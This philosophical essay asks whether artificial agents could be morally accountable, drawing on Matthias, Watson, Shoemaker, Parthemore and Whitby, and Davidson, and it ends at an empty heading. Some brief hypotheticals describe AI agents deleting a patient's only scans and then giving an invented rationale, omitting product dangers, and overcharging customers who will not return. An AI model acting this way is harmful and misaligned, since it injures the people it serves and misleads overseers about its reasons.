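# What holding an artificial agent morally accountable would require

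## What it means to hold an agent to account

Someone is morally accountable when she must answer to others for what she did, and they may blame or sanction her if her answer is not good enough. People mostly reserve accountability for adult human beings, though they also extend it, less comfortably, to companies and other groups. An artificial agent is a machine or program that chooses its own steps in pursuing goals, such as a robot or a language model (a program that produces text) with access to software tools. It is an open question whether such an agent could be accountable, and whether it would make any sense to blame it for ruining a business or injuring a child. Philosophers developed most of the concepts for deciding this before such machines existed, in debates about free will and about people whose childhood or illness makes it doubtful how much others may fairly expect of them.

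Causing a harm, being legally liable for it and being morally responsible for it are different things. *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias's 2004 article on learning machines, uses a candle to show how people divide responsibility between a user and a manufacturer. Suppose Anna lights a candle at dinner and uses it normally, but it explodes and burns down her neighbour's flat. Anna caused the fire, but she is not morally responsible for it, because she had no reason to expect an explosion. The candle company may be liable for the damage even though nobody who works there did anything wrong, because many legal systems make the manufacturer of a defective product pay without proof of carelessness. If Anna had read a recall notice, disliked her neighbour and lit the candle anyway, she would still have caused the fire, but she would also be morally to blame and might well face legal action.

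The moral question can also remain after the legal one is settled. Matthias points out that where nobody is legally liable, people can still ask who ought, on moral grounds, to bear responsibility. A legislature can settle liability by making owners pay for what their robots do, or by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance, but it cannot make anyone blameworthy by passing a law. A statute that made an artificial agent liable, with its own fund to pay from, would therefore not settle whether the agent was morally accountable.

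Anna is innocent in the first version because she lacks knowledge, one of the two traditional conditions of moral responsibility. The other is control. In Matthias's formulation, the agent must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to decide freely among a suitable set of alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that are nearly equivalent to these two, splitting control into causal influence over the outcome and freedom of choice.

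Knowledge here includes what the agent should have known, and that standard changes over time. The same encyclopedia entry describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, when worms were new. It spread far faster than he expected. Nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse from a programmer today, but it is debatable whether he was negligent at the time.

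Control is harder to define. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out, challenges the seemingly natural requirement that the agent could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to perform some act and stands ready to interfere with his deliberations if he wavers. Jones acts for his own reasons without wavering, so Black never intervenes. Jones seems responsible even though he had no alternative. Critics reply that Black needs some sign of what Jones will do. If the sign guarantees the act, the story assumes determinism, which is in dispute. If it does not, Jones may have had an alternative.

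John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used such cases to develop a positive account, on which responsibility depends on whether the process that actually produced the act was the agent's own and was responsive to reasons, including moral ones. On that account, the fact that a program runs deterministically would not settle whether it is responsible. That would depend on how its conduct varies with the reasons it encounters and on whether the process that produces the conduct is its own.

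### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Even when both conditions hold, "she is responsible" can mean more than one thing, as Gary Watson argued in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). He was replying to Susan Wolf, who had criticised theories on which a person is responsible for whatever comes from her "real self", roughly her settled values. Wolf thought such theories tie bad acts to a person without accounting for the deeper judgment that blame involves.

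Watson answered that there are two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability, and that neither is superficial. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses her own values or character, which is enough to call her conduct cruel, generous or shoddy. Accountability involves other people, who demand certain conduct from her and respond adversely when she fails to meet the demand. Adverse treatment raises questions of fairness that a judgment of character does not, and for Watson this is why control matters so much to accountability. His principle, as quoted in The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's notes on the essay, is that sanctions are unfair unless people have "a reasonable opportunity to avoid incurring them".

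The student has an objection worth keeping. People blame the dead, who can feel no disapproval and suffer no penalty, so perhaps liability to sanctions is not the core of blame. If that is right, a machine's inability to feel blame would not by itself put it beyond blame. (The dead, however, were once able to answer for themselves, and it may be that past ability which keeps the practice intelligible.)

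In Wolf's fictional case, JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up to be the same sort of tyrant and is happy to be one. His cruelty expresses what he values, but his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong, and Wolf doubts that it is fair to hold him responsible. In terms of Watson's two kinds of responsibility, the cruelty is attributable to JoJo, but his accountability for it is in doubt.

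David Shoemaker added a third sense in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). Someone is answerable for an act when others can ask for the reasons she took to justify it, then assess and respond to them. His example is a mother who judges her serial killer son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. Her care is attributable to her because it reveals something deep about who she is. But asking her to justify it would be pointless, he thought, because it never rested on reasons.

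Shoemaker separates answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In the first, George ignores years of hints and buys Martha carnations, which she dislikes, for every anniversary. She is privately disappointed but does not want him penalized. In the second, she discovers that he has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. George is answerable for the carnations because choosing them shows what he thinks is important. He is accountable for the affairs because they violate a demand that defines the marriage. For Shoemaker, to hold someone to account "is precisely to sanction that person".

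Angela Smith (2012) rejected the three-way division. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply that shares Shoemaker's main title, she argued that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She held that George is simply answerable in both stories, because what he does reflects his own judgments, and that Martha has reason to react more harshly to the affairs because they are the more serious failing. Smith then retold the carnations story so that Martha finally loses patience and reproaches him. George has done nothing different in that version, so Martha's reaction can hardly be what turns him from answerable to accountable. Smith also thought Shoemaker's definition of attributability was too broad. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a sufferer wants and does, yet hardly anyone holds the sufferer responsible for those desires and actions,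 which Smith explained by saying that the sufferer is not answerable for them. She suspected that a shared history does supply reasons for the killer's mother's care, but she conceded that examples could not settle the matter.

Smith may be right about people. A normal adult has all three capacities, so a theory that doesn't separate them goes wrong, if at all, only in unusual cases. We can't assume the same of an artificial system. It might give fluent reasons on request without having any values for its acts to express, or it might have something like stable values but be unaffected by any sanction. So it seems safer to keep the senses of responsibility separate when judging machines, even for a reader who finds Smith persuasive. Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, takes a similar line on human beings at the margins of responsibility. According to a review in Notre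 Dame Philosophical Reviews, such an agent may be responsible in one sense but not another, and so open to only some responses.

*Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that builds on Watson, points out that calling someone to answer for an act requires attention to her capacities both when she acted and when she is called to answer. A defendant who has lost her mind since the act may have been responsible for it, but she cannot now answer for it.

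### Excuse and exemption

An agent can escape blame by having an excuse or by being exempt, and disputes about machines tend to confuse the two. Anna has an excuse for her exploding candle because of a fact about that one occasion, and she remains a responsible person who can be blamed for other things. A four-year-old who lights the same candle is exempt because he is not yet someone of whom people can reasonably demand better. The terms are Watson's, and the contrast comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay on the reactive attitudes, which are responses such as resentment and gratitude to the good or ill will in conduct. Strawson wrote that people take an objective attitude towards an exempt being, and see something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

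Whether an artificial agent could be accountable depends on whether it is exempt from accountability, as most people regard machines to be. This has to be settled before considering any excuse. An engineer's explanation that the agent misread an instruction can excuse the agent only if it could have been to blame in the first place. Exemption need not be total or permanent. Children grow out of it, some adults are exempt temporarily, and on Shoemaker's view a being can be exempt from accountability while its acts remain attributable to it.

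A being that is exempt from blame can still be owed moral concern. A moral agent is one that can appropriately be responsible for its actions and their consequences. A moral patient is a being to which moral agents owe consideration, whether or not it can be responsible itself. An ordinary adult is both, a candle is neither, and the four-year-old is a patient who is not yet fully an agent. A dog is also a patient, since it can suffer, but nobody blames it for knocking over a vase with its tail, an example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI.

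The same chapter implies that something could not be an agent without being a patient, on the grounds that there is no point in treating something as responsible unless the reactions of others can affect it, mentally or physically, and present machines lack that capacity. But this is a claim about the purpose of blame, and the case of the dead already gives some reason to doubt it.

### The responsibility gap

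Much of the interest in the question comes from a worry about human responsibility. Matthias began with the ordinary rule for machines. If a device works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for what it does, because she could learn from the manual what to expect and so had control. If it departs from the specification, as when a candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Learning machines disrupt this division of responsibility because the rules they act on are not fixed in the factory.

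Matthias's plainest example is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had altered its own parameters since it was installed. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and Matthias counts them as a feature of the method, not as defects in the usual sense. He concluded that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control to assume responsibility, and he called this the responsibility gap. Society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap.

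Unlike the lift, a language model whose parameters stay fixed after release does not learn while in use. The argument still applies to it if its makers cannot foresee what it will do in a given situation, because the loss of control depends on that unpredictability.

The obvious reply is that somebody chose to install the lift. Matthias allows, in a note, that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such systems without advertising their dangers, but he treats that as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The concession matters more than he suggests, because it leaves a responsibility gap for the machine's particular act but a smaller gap, or none, for the decision to put an unpredictable machine where it could do harm. The thesis of the 2025 chapter is that autonomous systems do not necessarily create such a gap. On its account, developers who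 cannot predict a system's decisions have a heavier duty to think ahead about its effects.

In some apparent responsibility gaps, people are responsible, but it is hard to work out who they are and how much responsibility each bears. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. For example, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. In a true gap, nobody is responsible, so people who want to punish someone have no fitting target.

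If no human can be held accountable for a harm, the machine is the remaining candidate. Matthias did not propose holding it accountable; the gap he defined concerns the humans involved. The lack of an accountable human is also a poor argument for any particular candidate. People who want someone to answer for a harm have a motive to call the machine accountable, but their wish is not evidence that it is.

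### The questions in order

Whoever has to judge an artificial agent needs to settle four things.

1. Did the agent act for moral reasons? Wrongdoers usually act against such reasons, so the point is whether moral considerations were among the things it could weigh when it acted. This bears chiefly on answerability, since an agent that weighed nothing has no reasons of its own to give.
2. Was the act its own? This is the question of attributability. It also brings back the control condition, because somebody else chose how to build and train the agent.
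3. Can a community address it? To ask for reasons is to treat the agent as answerable, and to make a demand is to treat it as accountable; both presuppose that it can understand what others put to it.
4. Can a sanction reach it? This bears on accountability alone.

The answers are not equally important. If the act was not the agent's own, the inquiry should turn from the machine to the people around it. An agent that no sanction can reach may still have done wrong and owe an explanation. Smith would go further and say that the fourth question concerns only what others ought to do in response, not whether the agent is responsible.

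## The requirement of moral meaning

All four questions assume that the act was morally meaningful both to the agent and to the community of observers who judge it. In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, the cognitive scientists Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby (2012) write that holding an agent to account makes this assumption. They treat moral meaning as one case of meaning in general, which arises when an agent interacts with its surroundings and some things in them stand out as important.

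A person can be held morally accountable for an act only if it has moral meaning both to that person and to those holding them accountable. When a toddler repeats a slur he heard on the bus, the other passengers can't reasonably blame him, however much the word means to them, because it has no moral meaning to him. A woman who secretly breaks a promise to a dying friend has done something that matters to her, but nobody else can hold her accountable until they know about it and see it as a breach.

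With machines, the toddler's problem is the serious one. People readily see moral significance in what a machine does, especially when it hurts someone, but it is much harder to say what would make the act significant for the machine. Parthemore and Whitby devote most of their account to what an agent would have to be like for that to happen. They did not think the difficulty was special to machines. In *When is any agent a moral agent?* (2013), they called the question about artefacts a useful way into the discussion but ultimately misleading, because the larger question is what it takes for any agent to be a moral one. *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts* (2014), the journal version of their 2012 paper, kept the same conditions.

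### Motives, means and consequences

Parthemore and Whitby require that a moral agent produce the right consequences for the right reasons and by the right means. A sprinkler that puts out a fire may save a sleeping family, but it is not a moral agent because it had no reason for doing so. A lifeguard who rescues a swimmer only because he expects a reward has the wrong motive, and one who knocks an old man off the pier on his way to the water has used the wrong means. Parthemore and Whitby disagree here with writers on machine ethics such as Wendell Wallach, who, as they read him, thinks doing the appropriate things is enough.

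They acknowledged that most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would disagree, and in 2012 they left that argument for another occasion. In a later extended abstract, *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics*, Parthemore and Whitby argue that theories based on duty, character and consequences all have a necessary part to play, but that each tends to focus on its own part and lose sight of the others.

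If a moral agent must do the right thing for the right reasons, then a burglar is not a moral agent, and nobody could blame him for the burglary. Parthemore and Whitby can't want that. They seem to have confused what makes an act right with what makes someone responsible for her acts, right or wrong. The sensible reading is that a moral agent must be capable of acting for moral reasons, whether or not she does so on a given occasion. Their later definition of moral agency, as the capacity to take responsibility and be held responsible, fits that reading better.

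### The five conditions

Parthemore and Whitby require a moral agent to be embedded and embodied, alive, sophisticated in its use of concepts, self-aware, and able to use signs. They treat these conditions as nested, with the later ones depending on the earlier ones.

An agent is embedded if it belongs to a social and moral setting. On this view, moral agency depends on other moral agents and on a stock of moral reasoning that they share. Some of a person's moral thinking may be private, but some of it is social from the start. The agent also needs a body that lets it carry out the acts for which others hold it accountable and give them evidence of why they should.

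Parthemore and Whitby argue against treating a character in a computer simulation as a moral agent, even though it has surroundings there and a body of sorts, because a model of a thing is not the thing itself. That seems right about the character, but the argument works less well against a program that deletes real files or moves real money, because those actions are not models. Such a program can act on the world its observers live in, and they can use its records to see what it did. But it lacks bodily experience. Parthemore and Whitby follow the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors in thinking that meaning depends on such experience, so they would probably still reject the program for lacking it, not for being unable to act.

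Life is a more surprising condition. Parthemore and Whitby define it through autopoiesis, or self-making, a concept the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed to identify what all living things, and only living things, have in common. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes produces components that sustain the network and separate it from its surroundings. For example, a cell's chemical reactions make its membrane, which holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. A car factory makes cars, but somebody else has to build and repair it. Maturana and Varela called such systems allopoietic, and Parthemore and Whitby think these systems have at most the appearance of autonomy.

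DNA and evolution are not part of the definition. Maturana and Varela called organisms machines because they defined both by how their parts are organised, not by what they are made of. Parthemore and Whitby can therefore require life and still allow that an engineer might one day build a living thing from unfamiliar materials. They would even accept, in principle, a creature with no normal history, such as Swampman, a philosopher's imaginary exact copy of a man that comes into existence by accident.

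A moral agent must also have concepts well beyond those of most concept-using animals. Parthemore and Whitby hold that concepts and consciousness always occur together, but Jen Semler argues, according to the research lab MINT's summary of her article, that moral agency does not require consciousness. The most important concept is morality itself, which the agent must have both as a general category and as a guide to what to do in particular cases. She must see that if stealing is wrong then stealing this bicycle is wrong, and that if it is wrong for her brother to hit her then it is wrong for her to hit him. She must also be able to consider several wrongs together and work out what general kind they belong to. Finally, she must be able to examine her thoughts themselves, as well as the things they are about, and ask whether they are right. This requires at least an implicit grasp of what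 a concept is, which Parthemore and Whitby expected to be their most controversial requirement.

A moral agent needs self-awareness because responsibility attaches to someone in particular. Any creature with concepts has some implicit sense of itself, they believe, but a moral agent needs an explicit one. She must be able to think of herself as the one who did it. Otherwise she could not hold herself responsible, and they take that ability to be part of being responsible.

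The last condition is that the agent can use signs, meaning gestures, pictures or words that a community uses to stand for something else. Without them she could not show others that she is responsible. Language is not necessary, so someone who cannot speak or write could satisfy the condition by gesture.

Parthemore and Whitby found no existing artefact that met the conditions. One candidate was LIDA, a software model of human cognition. Its developers had written that it has a "volitional self" because it chooses some of its actions after deliberating. Parthemore and Whitby found it unclear whether LIDA was suitably embodied, whether it was alive and whether it had the right kind of concepts. They also complained that researchers in the field often didn't make clear whether they meant words such as "self" and "autonomy" literally. The complaint still applies when someone draws a moral conclusion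 from the statement that a program "decided" or "wanted" something.

### Why meaning is supposed to need life

Jordan Zlatev, a specialist in cognitive semiotics (the study of how minds make and use meaning), argues that meaning requires life. In *Meaning = Life (+ Culture)* (2002), he claims that a system can have meaning if and only if it has intrinsic value, and that only living systems have intrinsic value. He drew negative conclusions about the artificial systems of the time.

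The value is intrinsic in that it serves to preserve the system's own organisation. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium falls apart without it. A cleaning robot also heads for its charger when its battery runs low, but on Zlatev's view a low battery matters because a designer decided that it should. Parthemore and Whitby endorsed this view "fully and enthusiastically". They wrote that meaning has to be meaning for the agent herself, and that no external authority can settle it for her. They extended the point to moral meaning, which they thought must also ultimately rest on self-preservation.

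Zlatev later arranged meaning in a "semiotic hierarchy" of four levels, with life at the bottom, followed by consciousness, sign use and then language. In the original version, each level requires the ones beneath it, so nothing could have language without being conscious, or be conscious without being alive. Parthemore and Whitby modelled their nested conditions on this hierarchy, but added embodiment and embedding underneath and left out language at the top.

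Zlatev (2018) later loosened this hierarchy in *Meaning making from life to language*, conceding that the strict version resembled the medieval ladder of being, with man near the top. In the new version, the higher levels grow out of the lower ones and transform them, and the borders between levels are less sharp. He also added a level between individual experience and signs for what subjects share, such as joint activities and feelings. This addition fits the view Parthemore and Whitby already held, that moral thinking is partly social from the start. However, the revision doesn't make it much easier for a machine to qualify, because life is still the basic level.

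Even if Zlatev is right that a living thing has a stake in what happens to it, that doesn't show that only something with such a stake can act for moral reasons. A bacterium has a stake but can't act for moral reasons, so concepts and self-awareness must contribute a great deal to that ability. Moral reasons are also very often about somebody else. A nurse measuring out a drug needs to understand what an overdose would do to the patient, and her own survival is irrelevant.

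Parthemore and Whitby could reply that she understands harm only because she can be harmed herself. This may well be how people learn what harm is. But to exclude machines, it would have to be the only way to learn it, and neither they nor Zlatev's definition of meaning shows that. Christians who blamed Satan for his rebellion did not first establish that he regenerated his own components. Parthemore and Whitby might say that Satan counts as alive under some definition, since they leave the choice of definition somewhat open, but the more they stretch the word, the less the condition rules out. (People blame companies as well, which are not alive in any ordinary sense.)

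Other lists of requirements do not include life. In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) names physical embodiment, adaptive learning, empathy in action and an orientation towards the good as the primary requirements for a machine to become a moral agent. A robot could perhaps meet all of these without producing its own parts.

Being alive is more plausibly a condition for punishing an agent than for its understanding moral meaning. A penalty has to take away something that matters to the agent, and a system with no interest in its own continuation may have nothing of that kind to lose. Even if so, it would not follow that a lifeless agent could not understand what it had done.

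### Recognising a moral agent

Most of the five conditions concern what an agent is, which an observer can't simply see. Parthemore and Whitby therefore also say what an agent must do before anyone may appropriately call it a moral agent. They adapted three marks from work by Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels on how to tell whether animals have concepts:

- The agent can get from particular moral cases to general principles, and back again.
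- Its behaviour is flexible because of that ability, especially in new situations.
- It shows surprise or frustration when something violates its moral expectations.

Suppose a child learns that she must not read her sister's diary. If she works out that she should leave her father's letters alone too, and later hesitates over a friend's unlocked phone, she shows the first two marks. She shows the third if she is indignant when her sister reads *her* diary. Her indignation is evidence that she expects other people to follow the rule, which her obedience alone would not show.

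Parthemore and Whitby believed that no agent could show these marks without meeting all five conditions. This claim is risky because the marks are behavioural, and somebody could build a lifeless system that displays them. Parthemore and Whitby would then have to say either that the behaviour was not genuine or that one of the conditions was unnecessary. Surprise is especially hard to judge in a system that produces language, since it can print words of outrage whether or not anything has upset it.

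The obvious way to use behavioural evidence is to set a test. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). In Alan Turing's imitation game (1950), an interrogator puts written questions to a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral version restricts the conversation to morality, and the machine passes if the interrogators do no better than chance. Allen and his co-authors saw that interrogators might identify a machine because it was morally better than people, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which judges compare what the two agents did and say which was less moral.

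Parthemore and Whitby objected that the test mainly assesses results, whereas they care about how and why the agent reached them. Whitby had also argued in the 1990s that Turing meant his game to show how much depends on human attitudes, not to define intelligence. They object most strongly that a pass-or-fail test for whether someone can be responsible would be "grossly unethical", because people would draw unwarranted conclusions about anyone who failed it. No such general test exists for human beings, and as far as they knew nobody had ever seriously proposed one.

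This last objection is a good one against treating failure as proof that an agent does not act morally. It does not count against the test Bohn (2024) defends in *The Moral Turing Test*, because that test can only give a positive answer. On his view, passing is a good sufficient sign that an artificial intelligence acts morally. If a shy or inarticulate agent failed, the failure would prove nothing about it.

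Passing the Moral Turing Test may not be enough. In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, Thomas and Hussain (2023) object that the test measures how well an agent talks about morality, when morality is mainly a matter of what it does. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran a modified version in which they asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to tell moral evaluations by GPT-4, a language model, from human ones. Before participants knew where the evaluations came from, they rated GPT-4's as better on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. An advice columnist might do well on the same ratings and still cheat on her husband, so the ratings don't show how an agent behaves. They also don't show whether any of the considerations in the text mattered to the system that produced it, which is what Parthemore and Whitby wanted to know.

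### Mapping an agent's moral concepts

Parthemore and Whitby proposed mapping an agent's moral concepts, rather than giving it a test, to see what kind of moral understanding it has and how far that understanding extends. They used Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which represents concepts geometrically. Colours, for example, are positioned by their hue, saturation and brightness, with similar colours close together. A concept such as red is a region around its most typical examples.

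Parthemore had extended the theory so that concepts of every kind, from trees to democracy, fit in one larger space with three axes. The paper illustrates this with the concept LIE.

The first axis runs from the general to the specific. A lie is a kind of moral action, cheating on your taxes is a kind of lie, and cheating on your 2012 income taxes is more specific still. The second axis runs from the concrete to the abstract. A mask that presents a false face is a more concrete counterpart of a lie, while a lie to cover a lie, or a lie about lying, is more abstract. The third axis contains the alternatives, which come from varying the features that all lies share, such as how much false information the liar gives and how many important facts she leaves out. Varying these two features gives a range from lies of commission to lies of omission.

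A map like this could be informative about an artificial agent. Suppose a sales program never states a falsehood but regularly omits that a product is unsafe. Its concept of lying might cover false statements but not omissions, or it might have the full concept and ignore it. A single honesty score would not distinguish between these failings, though only an agent with the full concept could know that it was deceiving anyone.

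The method has two limits. Parthemore and Whitby's software is a mind-mapping program made to help people set out their own understanding of a subject, and an artificial agent might draw a good map that has little to do with how it behaves. A map also doesn't show how much moral understanding is enough. Parthemore and Whitby were right that accountability is not like a driving test, but a community deciding whether to blame an agent for a particular harm still needs a yes or a no at some point, and the map can only inform that judgment.

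### The moral stance

People often treat machines as though they were responsible or could be wronged, whatever philosophers conclude. Parthemore and Whitby call this taking the moral stance, by which they mean treating something, within limits, as if it were a moral agent. They think this is sometimes right and sometimes dangerous.

Their example of when it is right is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony made from 1999 to 2006. Parthemore and Whitby claim that kicking your AIBO is immoral in a way that abusing your laptop isn't, even though neither can feel anything. Their reason is that AIBO resembles a dog, above all in the role it fills, since Sony sold it as something owners could relate to as people relate to dogs. It also behaves a little like a dog. It doesn't look much like one, but they think looks matter least. They think kicking it is wrong in itself, and don't rest their case on the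 prediction that people who kick robots will go on to kick animals.

People can respond to the resemblance even when it isn't physical. In the early days of computing, users had heartfelt conversations with ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and were angry when somebody interrupted them. Soldiers have grown attached to robots that look nothing like people or animals.

Parthemore and Whitby think people should resist the impulse to blame military robots. An engineer who calls a drone autonomous may mean only that no human is directly controlling it at that moment, whereas a philosopher often means something like full moral agency. This ambiguity makes it easy to shift blame onto the machine, as a newspaper does when it reports that a drone killed someone rather than that a soldier used a drone to kill someone. If a battlefield robot malfunctions and kills a dozen civilians,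 Parthemore and Whitby say, the robot is clearly not responsible. They want the armed forces to settle how responsibility divides among the operator, the manufacturer and the people giving the orders, ideally before anyone uses the robot.

The contrast is useful, but the term "moral stance" covers two different attitudes here. People who refrain from kicking an AIBO are treating it as a moral patient, as they would a real dog, and not as responsible for anything. That treatment would carry more weight under relational theories, which base a being's moral standing on how people relate to it. Blaming a drone, however, means treating it as a moral agent. So although Parthemore and Whitby define the stance in terms of agency, their favourable example doesn't support holding a machine accountable, even as a pretence. It supports treating certain machines decently, which is compatible with never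 blaming them.

### Necessary conditions that allow exceptions

Parthemore and Whitby call their conditions "descriptive rather than stipulative", and explain that they are not ruling out by definition a moral agent that isn't alive or has no body. But they also say they believe the conditions are necessary. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if life is necessary for moral agency, then nothing lifeless is a moral agent.

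The two statements are consistent if "necessary" expresses a belief about the world, which could turn out to be false. European zoologists once had good reason to think that no mammal lays eggs. The claim was not true by definition, and the platypus eventually proved them wrong, but they could reasonably ask for strong evidence first. Parthemore and Whitby take much the same view of lifeless moral agents. A researcher who says that her lifeless artefact is a moral agent has to explain why people should believe her rather than take her words as a loose metaphor. On this view, they can also say, as they do, that an artificial moral agent is conceivable and on the face of it possible.

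Putting the burden there makes practical sense because people have an interest in blaming the machine, as the military cases show, and requiring an explanation makes that harder.

But a burden of this kind needs a reason. Every known moral agent has a liver, yet no one would require a candidate without one to justify the lack. Parthemore and Whitby give reasons for three of their conditions, in the form of questions. Why hold an agent responsible if it has no concept of right and wrong? How can anyone hold it responsible if it isn't aware of itself as the one who acted? What would moral agency be without any ability to communicate it? An advocate of the machine would find these very hard to answer. For the requirement of life, they offer only the general demand for a justification and Zlatev's theory of value, which someone could reject without obvious absurdity. It seems reasonable, then,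 to treat a lack of moral concepts or self-awareness as close to decisive against an artificial agent, and a lack of life as a reason for caution.

### The same standard for people

Critics of machine ethics sometimes complain that few people would meet a standard like Parthemore and Whitby's. In their later abstract, Parthemore and Whitby argue instead that people have been far too easy on themselves. They want to hold "artefactual and natural agent alike to a higher standard".

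One of their examples concerns failures to act. In Arizona, a self-driving Uber car failed to brake for a pedestrian, and critics of such machines point to cases of that kind. Yet people are generally quicker to excuse a person who lets someone die than one who kills, even where everything else is the same. Parthemore and Whitby doubt that anybody can justify the difference. Another example is the plea that one chose the lesser of two evils. Few people would accept that from a machine, they say, so people should stop accepting it from themselves. (This seems too quick. Some choices really do offer nothing better, and a machine that had to make one would have the same defence.)

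Following Jean-Paul Sartre, they ask that agents take responsibility. Someone who thinks she did right should be willing and able to defend her reasoning, and someone who knows she did wrong should admit it, including when she did it because she lacked the courage to do anything else. This doesn't require perfection, since everyone will make mistakes and no one should hold a machine to a higher standard than human beings can achieve.

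Raising the standard affects people and machines differently. An adult who falls short of it is more to blame than she thought, since she could have done better. Parthemore and Whitby argue that present artefacts fall short because they can make decisions or take responsibility only in a loosely metaphorical sense. They compare these artefacts to newborn babies, who also lack these capacities, though most babies develop them as they grow up.

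## Judging whether the agent acted for moral reasons

Acting for moral reasons requires acting, and much of what people's bodies do is not action. If a passenger's arm jerks during a seizure and tips hot coffee over the man beside her, it would make no sense for him to ask what she hoped to achieve. Elizabeth Anscombe built an account of action on this point in *Intention* (1957), arguing that what someone does is intentional if the question "Why?", asked to learn the person's reason, applies to it. The passenger can reject the question by explaining that she had a seizure, as can a man humming in a library by saying he didn't know he was humming. But a woman who says she was doodling "for no particular reason" accepts that the question applies, so her doodling is intentional.

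Anscombe also saw that the question "Why?" can apply to an act under one description and not under another. In her example, a man pumps water into the tank of a house after someone else has poisoned it. In moving his arm, he is pumping, filling the tank and poisoning the people who live there. If he doesn't know about the poison, we can ask why he is pumping but not why he is poisoning them.

When we judge a machine, we also have to ask about its act under the description that made it wrong. Suppose a software agent told to free up disk space deletes a folder holding the only copy of a patient's scans. "To free up space" may be a true answer to why it deleted the folder. But if nothing in the agent registered what the folder contained, there may be no answer to why it destroyed the scans.

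Donald Davidson argued that reasons are causes. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he analysed a reason as a desire, or some other favourable attitude, together with a belief that the act would serve it. Somebody can have a reason for an act, and do the act, without doing it for that reason. For example, a woman who visits her rich aunt in hospital may love her aunt and also want to stay in the will. Davidson held that she acted for whichever reason caused the visit, so if only the thought of the will made her go, that is why she went.

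The agent's desire and belief must cause the action in the right way, as Davidson later showed with a story about a climber. The climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and believes that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the other man's fall, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about how to describe the right way.

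Davidson's point matters especially for systems that produce language, because a language model will nearly always produce an answer to Anscombe's question. The answer is true only if the considerations it mentions helped to produce the act. An agent that deletes the scans and then prints a thoughtful paragraph about the hospital's storage costs may not have taken those costs into account. The paragraph is weak evidence of the agent's reasons unless somebody checks it against what the agent does when the costs are different.

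### The right thing for the right reason

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even children, because honesty is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. You couldn't tell this by watching him serve his regular customers, but you might if he served a tourist who would never return and knew nobody in town, since a shopkeeper who was honest from duty would still give her the right change.

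A sales program could resemble Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only because it is profitable. If its developers rewarded it for repeat business, it might quote fair prices for years and then overcharge the first customer who was certain not to come back. Its earlier fair prices wouldn't show that it had ever considered fairness. The shopkeeper is still a moral agent, because he could have acted from duty, but it is an open question whether a machine ever could.

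Nomy Arpaly's account of acting for moral reasons is less demanding than Kant's. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argued that someone deserves praise for an act if she does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not she believes it is right. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing, and he thinks himself wicked for failing to turn Jim in. On Arpaly's reading, Huck acts because Jim is a fellow human being, which is also what makes helping him right. Similarly, a person deserves blame when her act shows ill will or indifference to something that matters morally, whatever she tells herself.

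If Arpaly is right, an artificial agent wouldn't need a moral theory, or even the general concept of morality that Parthemore and Whitby require. It would need to respond to the right facts. It would also have to care about them in some sense, because Arpaly thinks praise depends on how deep the person's concern goes. She also assumes that Huck is the kind of being who can deserve praise. She explains why two people can deserve different amounts of praise for the same act, which leaves open whether a machine could deserve any.

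Alison Hills thinks acting for moral reasons takes more than responding to the right facts. In her example, Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat, asks a trustworthy friend whether it is wrong. The friend says it is, and Eleanor believes her without thinking further. Hills argued in 2009 that even if the friend is right and Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, Eleanor doesn't understand why. If she gives it up on her friend's word alone, she isn't acting for the reasons that make giving it up right.

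Hills listed six abilities that make up this kind of understanding. Suppose a receptionist reads a patient's test result aloud in the waiting room, which is wrong because the patient gave the information in confidence. Someone who understands why this is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can conclude that reading the result aloud was wrong if she is told that the information was given in confidence, and she can identify that as the reason if she is told only that the act was wrong. She can also draw both inferences in a similar case, such as a teacher telling the class about a pupil's family troubles.

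A language model might be very good at the explaining that Huck would do badly, so explanation by itself is a poor test for machines. An assessor should give more weight to the abilities that involve a new case, because they are harder to fake with a memorised answer.

### Three arguments for scepticism

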